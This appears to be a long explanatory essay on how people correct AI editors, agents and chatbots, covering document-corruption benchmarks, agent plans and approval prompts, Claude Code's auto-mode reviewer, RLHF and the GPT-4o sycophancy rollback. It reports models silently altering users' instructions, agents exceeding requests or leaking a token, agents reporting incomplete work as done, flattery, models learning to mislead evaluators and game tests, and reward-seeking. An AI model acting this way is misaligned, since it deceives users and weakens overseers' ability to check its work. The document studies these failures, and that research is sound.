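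The advantage depended on whether people were editing text or code. With DirectGPT, they rated their text results 1.58 points closer to the target, but the difference for code was only 0.10 points and could be due to chance. Participants explained that they could easily name a place in code, such as "the first inner for loop", but struggled to describe one in a long text. Selecting a passage lets the user identify the part to change without describing it, much as a column name does in a database.

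Three of the four tasks in each set called for local edits, such as replacing five words with synonyms, which suited DirectGPT. The fourth involved the whole text or drawing, and participants did it without selecting anything. The study also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is very old, and a current model would probably misunderstand fewer chat requests. Users would still have to check a rewritten text for changes they hadn't asked for, which one participant called "basically impossible". The study didn't count how many such changes the chatbot made or how many people noticed.

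### What happens when a model keeps rewriting a document

In Ning and colleagues' study, the participant who asked a chatbot for a different column could see the altered `JOIN` in a short query. An unwanted change is easier to miss in a document of several pages, and the next edit starts from the damaged version. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how this damage accumulates.

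The researchers used pairs of instructions that cancel out, so that they could detect damage without writing a correct answer for every edit. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into files by expense type and then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. The researchers ran ten such pairs in a row, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles and sheet music. They wrote a separate scoring program for each field. The recipe program, for instance, penalises a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter but not from 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms.

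These are the average scores for four of the 19 models, where 100 means that the content survived intact:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Every edit took place in a new session, so the long-conversation problem described earlier can't explain these losses. Longer documents made the losses worse. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents ten times as long.

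About 80% of the damage came from occasional failures in which a document lost at least ten points in one pair of edits, not from the steady decline the averages suggest. Someone who checked the first few edits and found nothing wrong could easily stop looking before a serious failure. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are probably harder to spot than deletions.

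Giving models tools for editing files didn't help. The four GPT models tested with such tools scored an average of six points lower after 20 edits. One reason may be that they often used the tools to rewrite files instead of making targeted changes. An interface that allows only local edits would prevent this.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the test as a stress test with little human checking and says that commercial systems can reduce the damage through verification and specialised tools. The edits were also more demanding than most corrections. Models had more trouble splitting, merging and categorising content than making small changes to wording, so a correction such as changing a date should do less harm. Python code was an exception to the general damage, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly.

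### Unrequested changes by newer models

Newer models will probably score higher on this test. GPT-5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the table and scored almost 57 points higher. There don't appear to be any published scores for models released since, but other tests show that models still make unrequested changes.

AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that two parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7% and GPT-6.2 Sol in 12.4%. The combined rate for all 13 non-Claude models was 5.8%. These changes are especially hard to catch in a new draft because there is no earlier version to compare it with, so the user has to check it against the original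 request.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examines repairs to computer code that pass their tests but change more than necessary. Telling the open-weight models in the study to preserve the existing code reduced the excess changes and made more of the repairs correct. Such an instruction only makes unwanted changes less likely, whereas DirectGPT's method prevents them in unselected text.

Even a careful comparison of the visible text can miss damage to a file's structure. *DocOps* (2026) reports that agents often made plausible edits while breaking formulas, styles, bookmarks or other parts of the document that don't appear in the text. For example, if an agent replaces a spreadsheet formula with a fixed number, the cell can still display the right total, and the mistake may appear only when someone changes a cell the formula used.

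### A correct date and two false sentences

Suppose the shop manager's report on New York City contains this paragraph:

> Our largest order of the year, worth $300, came in on 22 March and brought first-quarter sales to $500. The second quarter began with a $250 order on 8 April.

She learns that the date of the large order is wrong and should be 2 April. She selects it, types the correction and sees this difference:

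```diff
- Our largest order of the year, worth $300, came in on 22 March.
+ Our largest order of the year, worth $300, came in on 2 April.
```

The edit makes the change she asked for and leaves the rest of the paragraph untouched. But the order no longer belongs to the first quarter, so first-quarter sales were $200, not $500. The second quarter began with the $300 order, so the third sentence is wrong too. Neither sentence mentions 22 March, so searching for the old date wouldn't find them.

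If she had corrected the date in the `orders` table and rerun her query, the database would have returned 200, because the query explicitly computes the total from the order dates. The total in the paragraph also depends on those dates, but only a reader who understands the paragraph can tell.

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether models find the other sentences that need to change after a fact in a document is edited. It uses 89 artificial research papers, and the software that generated them recorded which sentences depend on which facts. In one paper, the number of documents in a collection changes from 215 to 80. The model then has to correct other mentions of 215, as well as a description of the collection as "neither tiny nor sprawling" and a reference to "a few hundred items".

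Models corrected almost all the sentences that repeated the old number or used a standard label such as "medium-scale". When the connection to the number was only implied, the five systems corrected between 14.8% and 70.5% of the sentences. Claude Opus did best, but its score fell to 55.5% when it was asked to write a plan first. The papers are artificial, so these percentages may not carry over to ordinary documents, but the problem is common. When Kruthof had a model search 199 real papers for descriptions that depend on a number, it found some in 37.2% of them.

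People can't reliably find the remaining contradictions. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research showing that readers struggle to notice contradictions in unfamiliar factual texts, especially when the conflicting passages are far apart. The manager might notice the problem in a three-sentence paragraph she wrote herself, but she is less likely to notice it if the $500 is on page 12.

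The conflicting information may even be in another file. In one test from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a user tells an agent that the approved exchange rate has moved from 0.92 to 0.88, but company records show that 0.92 still applies for the period. GPT-5.6 Sol had a second agent change the number anyway, which mispriced every euro item in the test. A display of the changes would have shown only a single correction.

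### Finding the consequences without rewriting everything

DirectGPT changes only the selected text, which protects the rest of the document but also prevents the model from correcting errors there. If the manager selects only the date, the two false sentences stay in the report. The model could fix them if she let it rewrite the whole report, but it could also damage everything else.

InkSync's format suggests a compromise in which the model searches the whole document for sentences that the new date affects and proposes a separate edit for each one. The manager would see a proposed change from "$500" to "$200" and decide whether to accept it. She would still have to find any sentences that the model missed, but she wouldn't have to check the whole report for unwanted changes.

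To make that search more reliable, *LEDGER* (2026) first maps which sections of the document refer to or depend on one another. One of its test requests is to revise a theorem's result and check that the proofs that depend on it still hold. For the manager's report, such a map could link the order date to the quarterly total. But software has to infer most of these links from the prose, so the map can miss a dependency just as the model can.

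Accepting edits one by one also causes a problem when the edits depend on each other. If the manager accepts the new date but dismisses the new total, she introduces a contradiction even though the edit she accepted was correct. InkSync has a button for accepting all the edits from one chat request, but it doesn't show which ones belong together. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a test of how well AI systems preserve the rest of an Office file when they edit it, proposes a future version that would cover a similar case, where the system has to undo one approved change, keep another, and recalculate whatever depends on them.

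## Editing an agent's plan and approving its actions

An agent can act on its own mistakes, whereas a mistake in a report does no harm until someone relies on it. Users do best to correct an agent's mistakes before it starts, so many agents propose a plan and wait for the user to change or accept it.

Suppose the shop manager asks an agent to send a discount code to everyone who ordered from New York in the first quarter. The agent proposes four steps:

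1. Find the first-quarter orders from New York.
2. Look up each customer's email address.
3. Write a message containing the code.
4. Send the message.

She can edit, add or delete steps before she accepts the plan. While the agent works, it may stop to ask a question, such as how long the code should be valid, or to get permission before it sends anything. She can also interrupt it. If the agent takes "New York" to mean the state, the customer in Buffalo will get the code too. She could prevent this by adding "City" to step 1. At step 4 she would have to spot the Buffalo customer among the recipients. After step 4 the code will already have been sent, and she can only apologize.

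Like SQLucid's explanation, the plan is a list of steps that the user can rewrite. But SQLucid's steps describe an existing query, and fixed rules keep the steps and the query consistent. The plan describes work that hasn't been done yet, and a language model decides how to carry out each step.

### Magentic-UI and Cocoa

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft research prototype, follows this sequence. A lead agent writes the plan and assigns each step to a specialist agent that can browse the web, write code or read files. The user edits the steps directly or types a request for changes, and nothing runs until they accept the plan. The user can later pause the work and take over the agent's browser, for example to pick a different seat on a shuttle bus.

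Magentic-UI asks for approval based on how hard an action would be to reverse. Its developers labelled each type of action in advance. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button could open a menu or place an order, so a language model judges each click.

On their own, the agents correctly answered 30.3% of 162 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web searches, calculations and reading files. They correctly answered 51.9% when working with a simulated user that had a human-written solution to each question. The agents asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, and Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light human feedback can help a great deal. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agents gave none, and its solutions often contained the right answer. Those tasks could account for as much as 18 of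 the 21.6 percentage points gained.

Twelve real users then used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare the prices of aquarium passes, all at the same time. Many edited the plan to add preferences that the agents couldn't have known, but three were disappointed when the system didn't adopt their changes. Some noticed errors but didn't correct them. One participant saw that the aquarium prices hadn't come from the official website and said "I'm just gonna trust it". Another accepted five recipes out of six as probably good enough. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't report how many errors people found or fixed.

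Magentic-UI users mostly correct instructions. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) also lets users correct the results of each step. It puts the plan inside a document editor for researchers, where the user can assign any step to the agent or to themselves. If the agent's search returns a list of papers, the user can delete irrelevant ones, add any it missed, and have later steps use the corrected list. The user can also change the rest of the plan after seeing the first results.

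Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one question from their own projects and a chat window with the same underlying agent for another. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed with Cocoa and removed about 16% of the items the agent had found. They gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, and the chat a 3 (p = 0.005). Ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. The questions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether the edits improved the results.

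In these sessions, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, partly to see what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week in their own research and kept more steps for themselves, especially those involving arguments or strategic decisions. One often kept the last step because it concerned the project's new idea, and they didn't trust the agent with that. Short laboratory studies may therefore overstate how much work people want to delegate.

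### More control, but no measurable gain in accuracy

Data analysis allows a firmer test because its tasks have right answers. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary chat with two designs that let the user edit the AI's assumptions before it writes the code that depends on them. The "phasewise" version shows all of the assumptions about the data, then a plan for the whole task, then the code. The "stepwise" version shows the assumptions and code for one small step at a time.

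Eighteen people who regularly analysed data with Python did two tasks with each version. The researchers had chosen tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. For instance, when asked for the five best-rated Nivea products, it overlooked some of Nivea's sub-brands and didn't clean up the ratings column. Participants knew they were supposed to find such mistakes. If they said they had finished while an error remained, the researcher pointed it out and they carried on.

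| Version | Tasks attempted | Times users declared success too early | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Phasewise | 36 | 10 | 2 |
| Stepwise | 36 | 8 | 4 |

Participants felt significantly more in control with the two editable versions and found it easier to intervene and to check the work. But the differences in how often they declared success too early could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61), there were too few unsolved tasks to compare, and completion times did not differ significantly. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The participants were experienced analysts who expected errors, yet they declared success too early 31 times in 108 tasks, and those answers would have stayed wrong without the researcher's hints.

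Edits could also undo other edits. If someone changed an early assumption after correcting a later step, the software regenerated everything below the change and discarded that correction. Some participants therefore avoided editing the early parts, even when the mistake was there. One wanted the software to highlight the parts that a change had made invalid and leave the rest alone.

### Plans that users made worse

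*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how often people spoil a plan that was already good, which none of the studies above did. The study gave 248 people six everyday tasks with an agent that started with a good plan for three of them and a faulty plan for the other three. One group could only watch. The others could edit the plan, correct the agent's actions one by one, or do both. The tasks were simulated, so no money changed hands.

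These are the shares of correct results for three of the tasks and for all six together:

| Task | Where the agent had trouble | Watching only | Editing the plan | Correcting actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set and change alarms | Almost nowhere | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Make two currency trades | The plan combined them in one step | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | It often picked an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
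| All six | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

On the alarm task, people who edited plans were correct 20 percentage points less often than those who only watched. If the groups were otherwise alike, editing spoiled about a fifth of the results that would have been correct. The example in the first section assumed that f, the chance of spoiling a right answer, was one in twenty. Some of this damage probably came from the plan editor. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so a change that made sense in English could still break the plan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a current model would probably handle an untidy plan better.

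The same rule caused the failure on the currency task, where the plan put two trades in one step and the agent carried out only one. People who could edit the plan had to notice this and split the step, and few did. Those who could only correct actions had no way to add the missing trade, so none succeeded. Cocoa lets users change the plan midway, which would give them another chance to split the step. On the Japan trip, the plan was fine and the mistake appeared only when the agent chose an itinerary, so being able to correct actions helped. Even then, more than three-quarters of the results were wrong.

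He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Averaging the published figures for the two groups that couldn't edit plans shows that people trusted 87% of both the good plans and the faulty ones. Trusting a faulty plan wasn't always a mistake, because a plan with a missing detail sometimes worked anyway. But the unedited currency plan never worked, and about 84% trusted it. Letting people edit the plans made them less confident but did not make their trust more accurate. Being involved in both stages increased their workload.

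### Approval prompts that mostly receive a yes

An approval prompt requires less from the user than a plan does, and it appears just before the agent acts. But it is a weak repair control because the user can stop an action but can't say what should happen instead. Four of Magentic-UI's 12 participants asked for a third option besides yes and no.

The best field data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask before every command or change to a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. An undated earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, puts the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

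A high approval rate is just what one would expect from careless users, but also from careful users of an agent that rarely does anything wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous:

| User | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request and judges it correctly | 30 of 30 | 0 of 970 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | 1 of 30 | 29 of 970 | 97% |

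To tell these users apart, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous. Anthropic had an outside company run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

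This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%, though it may overstate the problem. The testers were working in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to look for weaknesses in manual approval, which it was about to replace as the default.

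Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. People may well read plans more closely, because a plan appears once and describes the work in terms of what the user wants, while a command may be a line of code in the middle of a long series. But the 39% figure doesn't show how many of the rejected plans were bad, and some users may have rejected a sound plan because they had thought of something to add.

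### From approving every action to stepping in

Claude Code's users also manually approve actions less often as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Users also interrupted it more often as they gained experience, with interruptions rising from about 5% of work steps to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from checking each action to stepping in when something looks wrong.

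That may be right, but neither figure measures how well they supervise. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes Anthropic's caveat that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise may come from users eventually changing that setting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions. An interruption can be a correction, a new idea or a mistake.

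The agent can also stop on its own. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that, on complex tasks in the same study, Claude Code paused for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. These pauses help only if the agent can detect gaps in its own knowledge and asks about the right thing. The menus that language models write also have to ask about the right thing. For example, an agent that treats "New York" as clearly meaning the state won't ask whether the user meant the city.

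Anthropic tries to reduce careless approval by having software do most of the approving. In March 2026 it introduced *Auto mode for Claude Code*, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they run, and in August it began making this mode the default. If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer way to continue. It prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

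The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic's article doesn't include the false-alarm rate for this test, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier post, Anthropic reported that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, but let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged in that post that someone who reviews every action carefully might be worse off after switching. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that the reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

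Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

Automatic review reduces the number of interruptions. The company behind the coding tool Cursor reports that its own reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of chats in this mode include any interruption. People might read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, but neither company has published evidence of that.

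These reviewers check for danger, not misunderstandings. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised that the action was risky but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" some proposed code doesn't give permission to overwrite its shared history. The manager's problem is even harder to catch, because she asked the agent to email customers in New York and a message to Buffalo appears to fit that request. A reviewer would have little reason to block it, so the plan remains the best place for her to correct the mistake.

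### Actions that no one can take back

How much of a mistake the manager can reverse depends on what the agent has done:

| Action | What the manager can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Read the orders | Run a corrected query |
| Change a document that has a saved earlier version | Restore that version |
| Delete a file that has no backup | Probably nothing |
| Send a discount code to the wrong customer | Cancel the code, but not the message |

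The same action can belong in different rows, depending on how the system is set up. Auto mode lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without review, partly because programmers normally keep a history of those files and can inspect every change. Leaks are harder to reverse than deletions. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Deleting the copy would not have shown whether anyone had already used the token.

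Software can save checkpoints for the actions that people can reverse. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for developers whose agents work together by sending each other messages. It saves the state of every agent before each message. The developer can go back to any message, edit it and let the agents continue from there, and AGDebugger keeps the original run for comparison. Several of Magentic-UI's users had asked for something similar, so that they could correct a finished step without starting again.

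Eight people used AGDebugger for half an hour to repair a run that had ended in a wrong answer. They started with a list of the errors earlier participants had found. More than half of their 24 edits gave an agent more specific instructions, such as to sort a table of baseball statistics before reading the top row. Only two of the eight got the agents to the right answer. Yet participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 on average, another case in which people liked a tool much more than their results would suggest.

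Finding the place to edit took a long time. The two runs in the study contained 71 and 90 messages, and an earlier group of participants had spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they changed anything. After an edit, people often couldn't tell whether it had worked, because the agents might have behaved differently on a second attempt without it. The two participants who succeeded both edited messages near the beginning. Epperson and colleagues suspect that late edits had less effect because the model still had so many earlier messages to work from. Two successes are weak evidence, but they also favour correcting the plan over correcting what follows from it.

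Resetting to a checkpoint in AGDebugger restores the agents but doesn't undo their effects on the outside world, such as a sent email. For a web page, the checkpoint saves only the address and scroll position, which Epperson and colleagues call "good enough" because no tool could save the state of someone else's website. If an agent had put a pizza in a shopping basket, a reset might return the agent to the menu with the pizza still in the basket.

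Resetting the agent can even make things worse. Suppose the manager discovers the Buffalo mistake after the emails have gone out, resets the agent to step 1 and corrects the plan. The agent won't remember sending the emails, so it will email the customers in New York City a second time. A safe reset would require a separate record of the agent's external actions, which the agent would have to check before acting again.

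### Obstacles that the agent doesn't mention

All these controls depend on the user being able to find out what happened. Mozannar and colleagues report that four of their 12 participants were disappointed when Magentic-UI collected only the options visible without scrolling. Those participants noticed the omission, but an incomplete result can easily look complete, especially if the agent doesn't mention what prevented it from finishing.

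In the manager's case, the file with February's email addresses might be missing. The agent could send the code to only the January and March customers, then report that it had emailed the first-quarter customers. Nothing in the report would look wrong, so she would have no reason to object. Reading it more carefully, using a better editor or adding a checkpoint wouldn't help, because she still wouldn't know that a step had failed.

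Software can report some failures without relying on the agent. When one of Cocoa's steps returns an error or finds no papers, the system alerts the user, who can retry the step or do it by hand. Every command that an agent runs also leaves a record. Anthropic's reviewer already uses this record of the agent's actions, along with the user's messages, but sees none of the agent's commentary, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. An interface could check the final report against this record and list every step of the plan whose commands failed or never ran.

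Such a list would be faithful in the same sense as SQLucid's explanations, because it would come from the agent's actions, not from its account of its reasoning or work. It would still miss some omissions. If the agent searched the remaining files and found only two of the three addresses, every command would have succeeded. To notice the omission, the manager would need to know how many customers to expect. A step in the plan that counts them before anything is sent would give her that number.

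## Ratings and AI-written critiques that feed into training

When the shop manager adds "City" to an agent's plan, she corrects one task, but the underlying model doesn't change and may again interpret "New York" as the state. When someone clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, the company may use that rating to train the next version of the model, though the answer itself stays the same. A consistent bias in people's ratings can therefore affect everyone who uses the next model, whereas a bad edit to a plan affects only one result.

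Some systems use one correction both to fix the current result and to improve later ones. DataTone, for instance, stored each menu choice and used it to rank the interpretations of later questions.

### A parser that learns from its users' answers

Yao, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction*, used people's answers to retrain the parser. They built on MISP, which asks users about doubtful choices but uses the answers to correct only the current query. The new system also stores each answer as a training example. After every 1,000 questions, the researchers retrained the parser on all the examples it had collected.

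Because MISP asks about only a few choices, the system also stores the ones it didn't ask about. Each stored choice has a weight:

| Situation | What the system stores | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| The parser gives its choice a probability of at least 0.95 | The parser's own choice | 1 |
| The parser asks, and the user confirms or corrects the choice | The user's choice | 1 |
| The parser asks, and the user rejects every option | The next option on the list | 0 |

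Training then reduces this quantity:

**loss = −average of [weight × log(probability of the stored choice)]**

The parser becomes more likely to repeat the stored choices, except those with a weight of zero, which have no effect. If it gives `state` a probability of 0.6, it asks the manager, who picks `city`, and `city` becomes more likely next time. But if it gives `state` a probability of 0.97, it doesn't ask, and its own mistake goes into the training data as a correct example. Yao and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests, under some simplifying assumptions, that such confident mistakes are the main reason the method performs worse than training on expert-written queries.

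On WikiSQL, the researchers trained a parser on 10% of the examples, then on users' answers as it handled the rest. It reached 77.6% accuracy, slightly below the 79.4% of a parser trained entirely on expert queries, and needed less than 10% as many annotations. (Each part of an expert's query counted as one annotation, as did each answer from a user.) Users answered no more than one question per request on average. A version that could always detect its own errors matched the expert-trained parser with only 6% of the annotations, so better confidence estimates would help.

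The method did much worse when the parser started with only 1% of the examples, and it fell well short of expert training on Spider's more complex queries. All the users were simulated and always answered correctly. Real people gained much less from MISP than simulated users did, and with this method, their wrong answers would enter the training data at full weight.

Yao and colleagues also tested simpler feedback, in which the user said only whether the query's result was right. The parser learned less from it, mainly because wrong queries counted as correct when they happened to return the right result, as the `state` query without the Buffalo order did. Yao and colleagues add that people often can't judge a result, since they wouldn't have asked if they knew the answer.

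A correct answer can teach the parser something that is wrong for the next user. If the manager's colleagues usually mean the city, the parser may become confident enough to stop asking, and someone who means the state will get the wrong total without being asked which they meant. The experiment couldn't detect this because every test question had only one reference query.

### How RLHF turns choices into training

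Chatbots learn from people's judgements mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A typical version has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. People do this for many thousands of requests.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score.
3. The chatbot's model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

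Developers use a reward model because training needs far more ratings than people could provide. They usually fit its scores to this formula:

**probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. The formula does not account for whether an answer is true, so a correct answer scores higher only if people tend to prefer it.

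A thumbs-up carries even less information than a choice between two answers. Suppose a chatbot tells the manager that first-quarter sales in New York were $650 and adds a neat monthly table. She likes the table and clicks thumbs-up. Her rating covers the whole reply, so training could make the model slightly more likely to draw such tables and to misread "New York" as the state. If she had noticed the mistake and clicked thumbs-down, training could have made the model slightly less likely to do either.

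| Feedback from the manager | What a developer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | She disliked something about the reply |
| Preferring a different reply | The other reply was better in some way |
| Choosing `city` in a menu | "New York" meant the city in this question |
| "You included Buffalo, but I meant the city" | What was wrong and how to fix it |

With enough ratings, some of this confusion disappears. Tables will appear in both right and wrong answers, so the blame they receive will average out. But if people regularly overlook a certain kind of mistake, or prefer replies that agree with them, more ratings will only teach the model that bias more reliably.

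Written feedback can give much more detail than a thumbs-down, which indicates only that something is wrong, but it takes more work. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a process in which annotators criticise a model's description of a video and the model uses the critique to write the final version. The critique therefore has to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one.

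### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it published a longer account on 2 May.

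According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the manager asks what the model thinks of a risky plan to open ten new shops. With invented scores, the two possible replies compare as follows:

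| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total without thumbs | Total with thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Praises the plan | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The primary signal still gives the candid reply a higher score, but it no longer determines the outcome. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The ratings plausibly contributed, but the accounts don't establish that they were the main cause.

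OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. Its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

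The user trial was a weak check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the update. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI reversed the update in stages:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update to users |
| 27 April | Decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and, late that night, changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation |
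| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The company could act this quickly because it still had the earlier model. But restoring that model removed the whole update, including any changes that had worked. It also couldn't undo decisions people had made on advice from the updated model.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Individual users could tell ChatGPT to be more critical of their ideas, but they couldn't change what it had learned from the ratings.

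### When evaluators accept more wrong answers

People can spot flattery if they look for it, but RLHF could also teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing, which would make errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models that are now very old.

Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They used two reward models for this, one built for the task and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. They trained a second model to write short programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

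They then had 35 people judge the story answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators could read the story or run the program, earned more for correct judgements, and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. These are the shares of wrong answers that they accepted:

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
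| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators' chance of noticing an error, d in the accuracy formula, fell from about 0.59 to 0.35. Errors were harder to notice because the story model's invented evidence had become more believable and its arguments more consistent. The programs had become harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators were no less careful than before, since they used the full three minutes on stories and spent slightly longer on programs.

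The story results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. They estimate that this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the text. The reward model didn't receive the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the obvious way to raise its score was to sound convincing.

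When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did this only for the general reward model and didn't repeat the study with people. In their rerun of the original setup, accuracy fell while reward rose. The newer model learned almost nothing with the shortened stories, but it didn't show this pattern. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the training.

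*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who said that many developers have to shorten texts and that real raters often can't check a long source. This fairly describes some rating work, but they had presented the setup as standard RLHF in their paper and hadn't mentioned these limits.

The study still shows that its participants accepted more wrong answers, but the criticism raises doubt about whether ordinary RLHF would produce models like these. The programming result is more robust, although its setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

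### Later training stages that side with the grader

Wen and colleagues measured how people responded to the trained models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied why models do what their developers want. A model may do so because the developers want it, or because it expects a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

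To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each side preferred, not how models behaved. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared them:

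**gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them**

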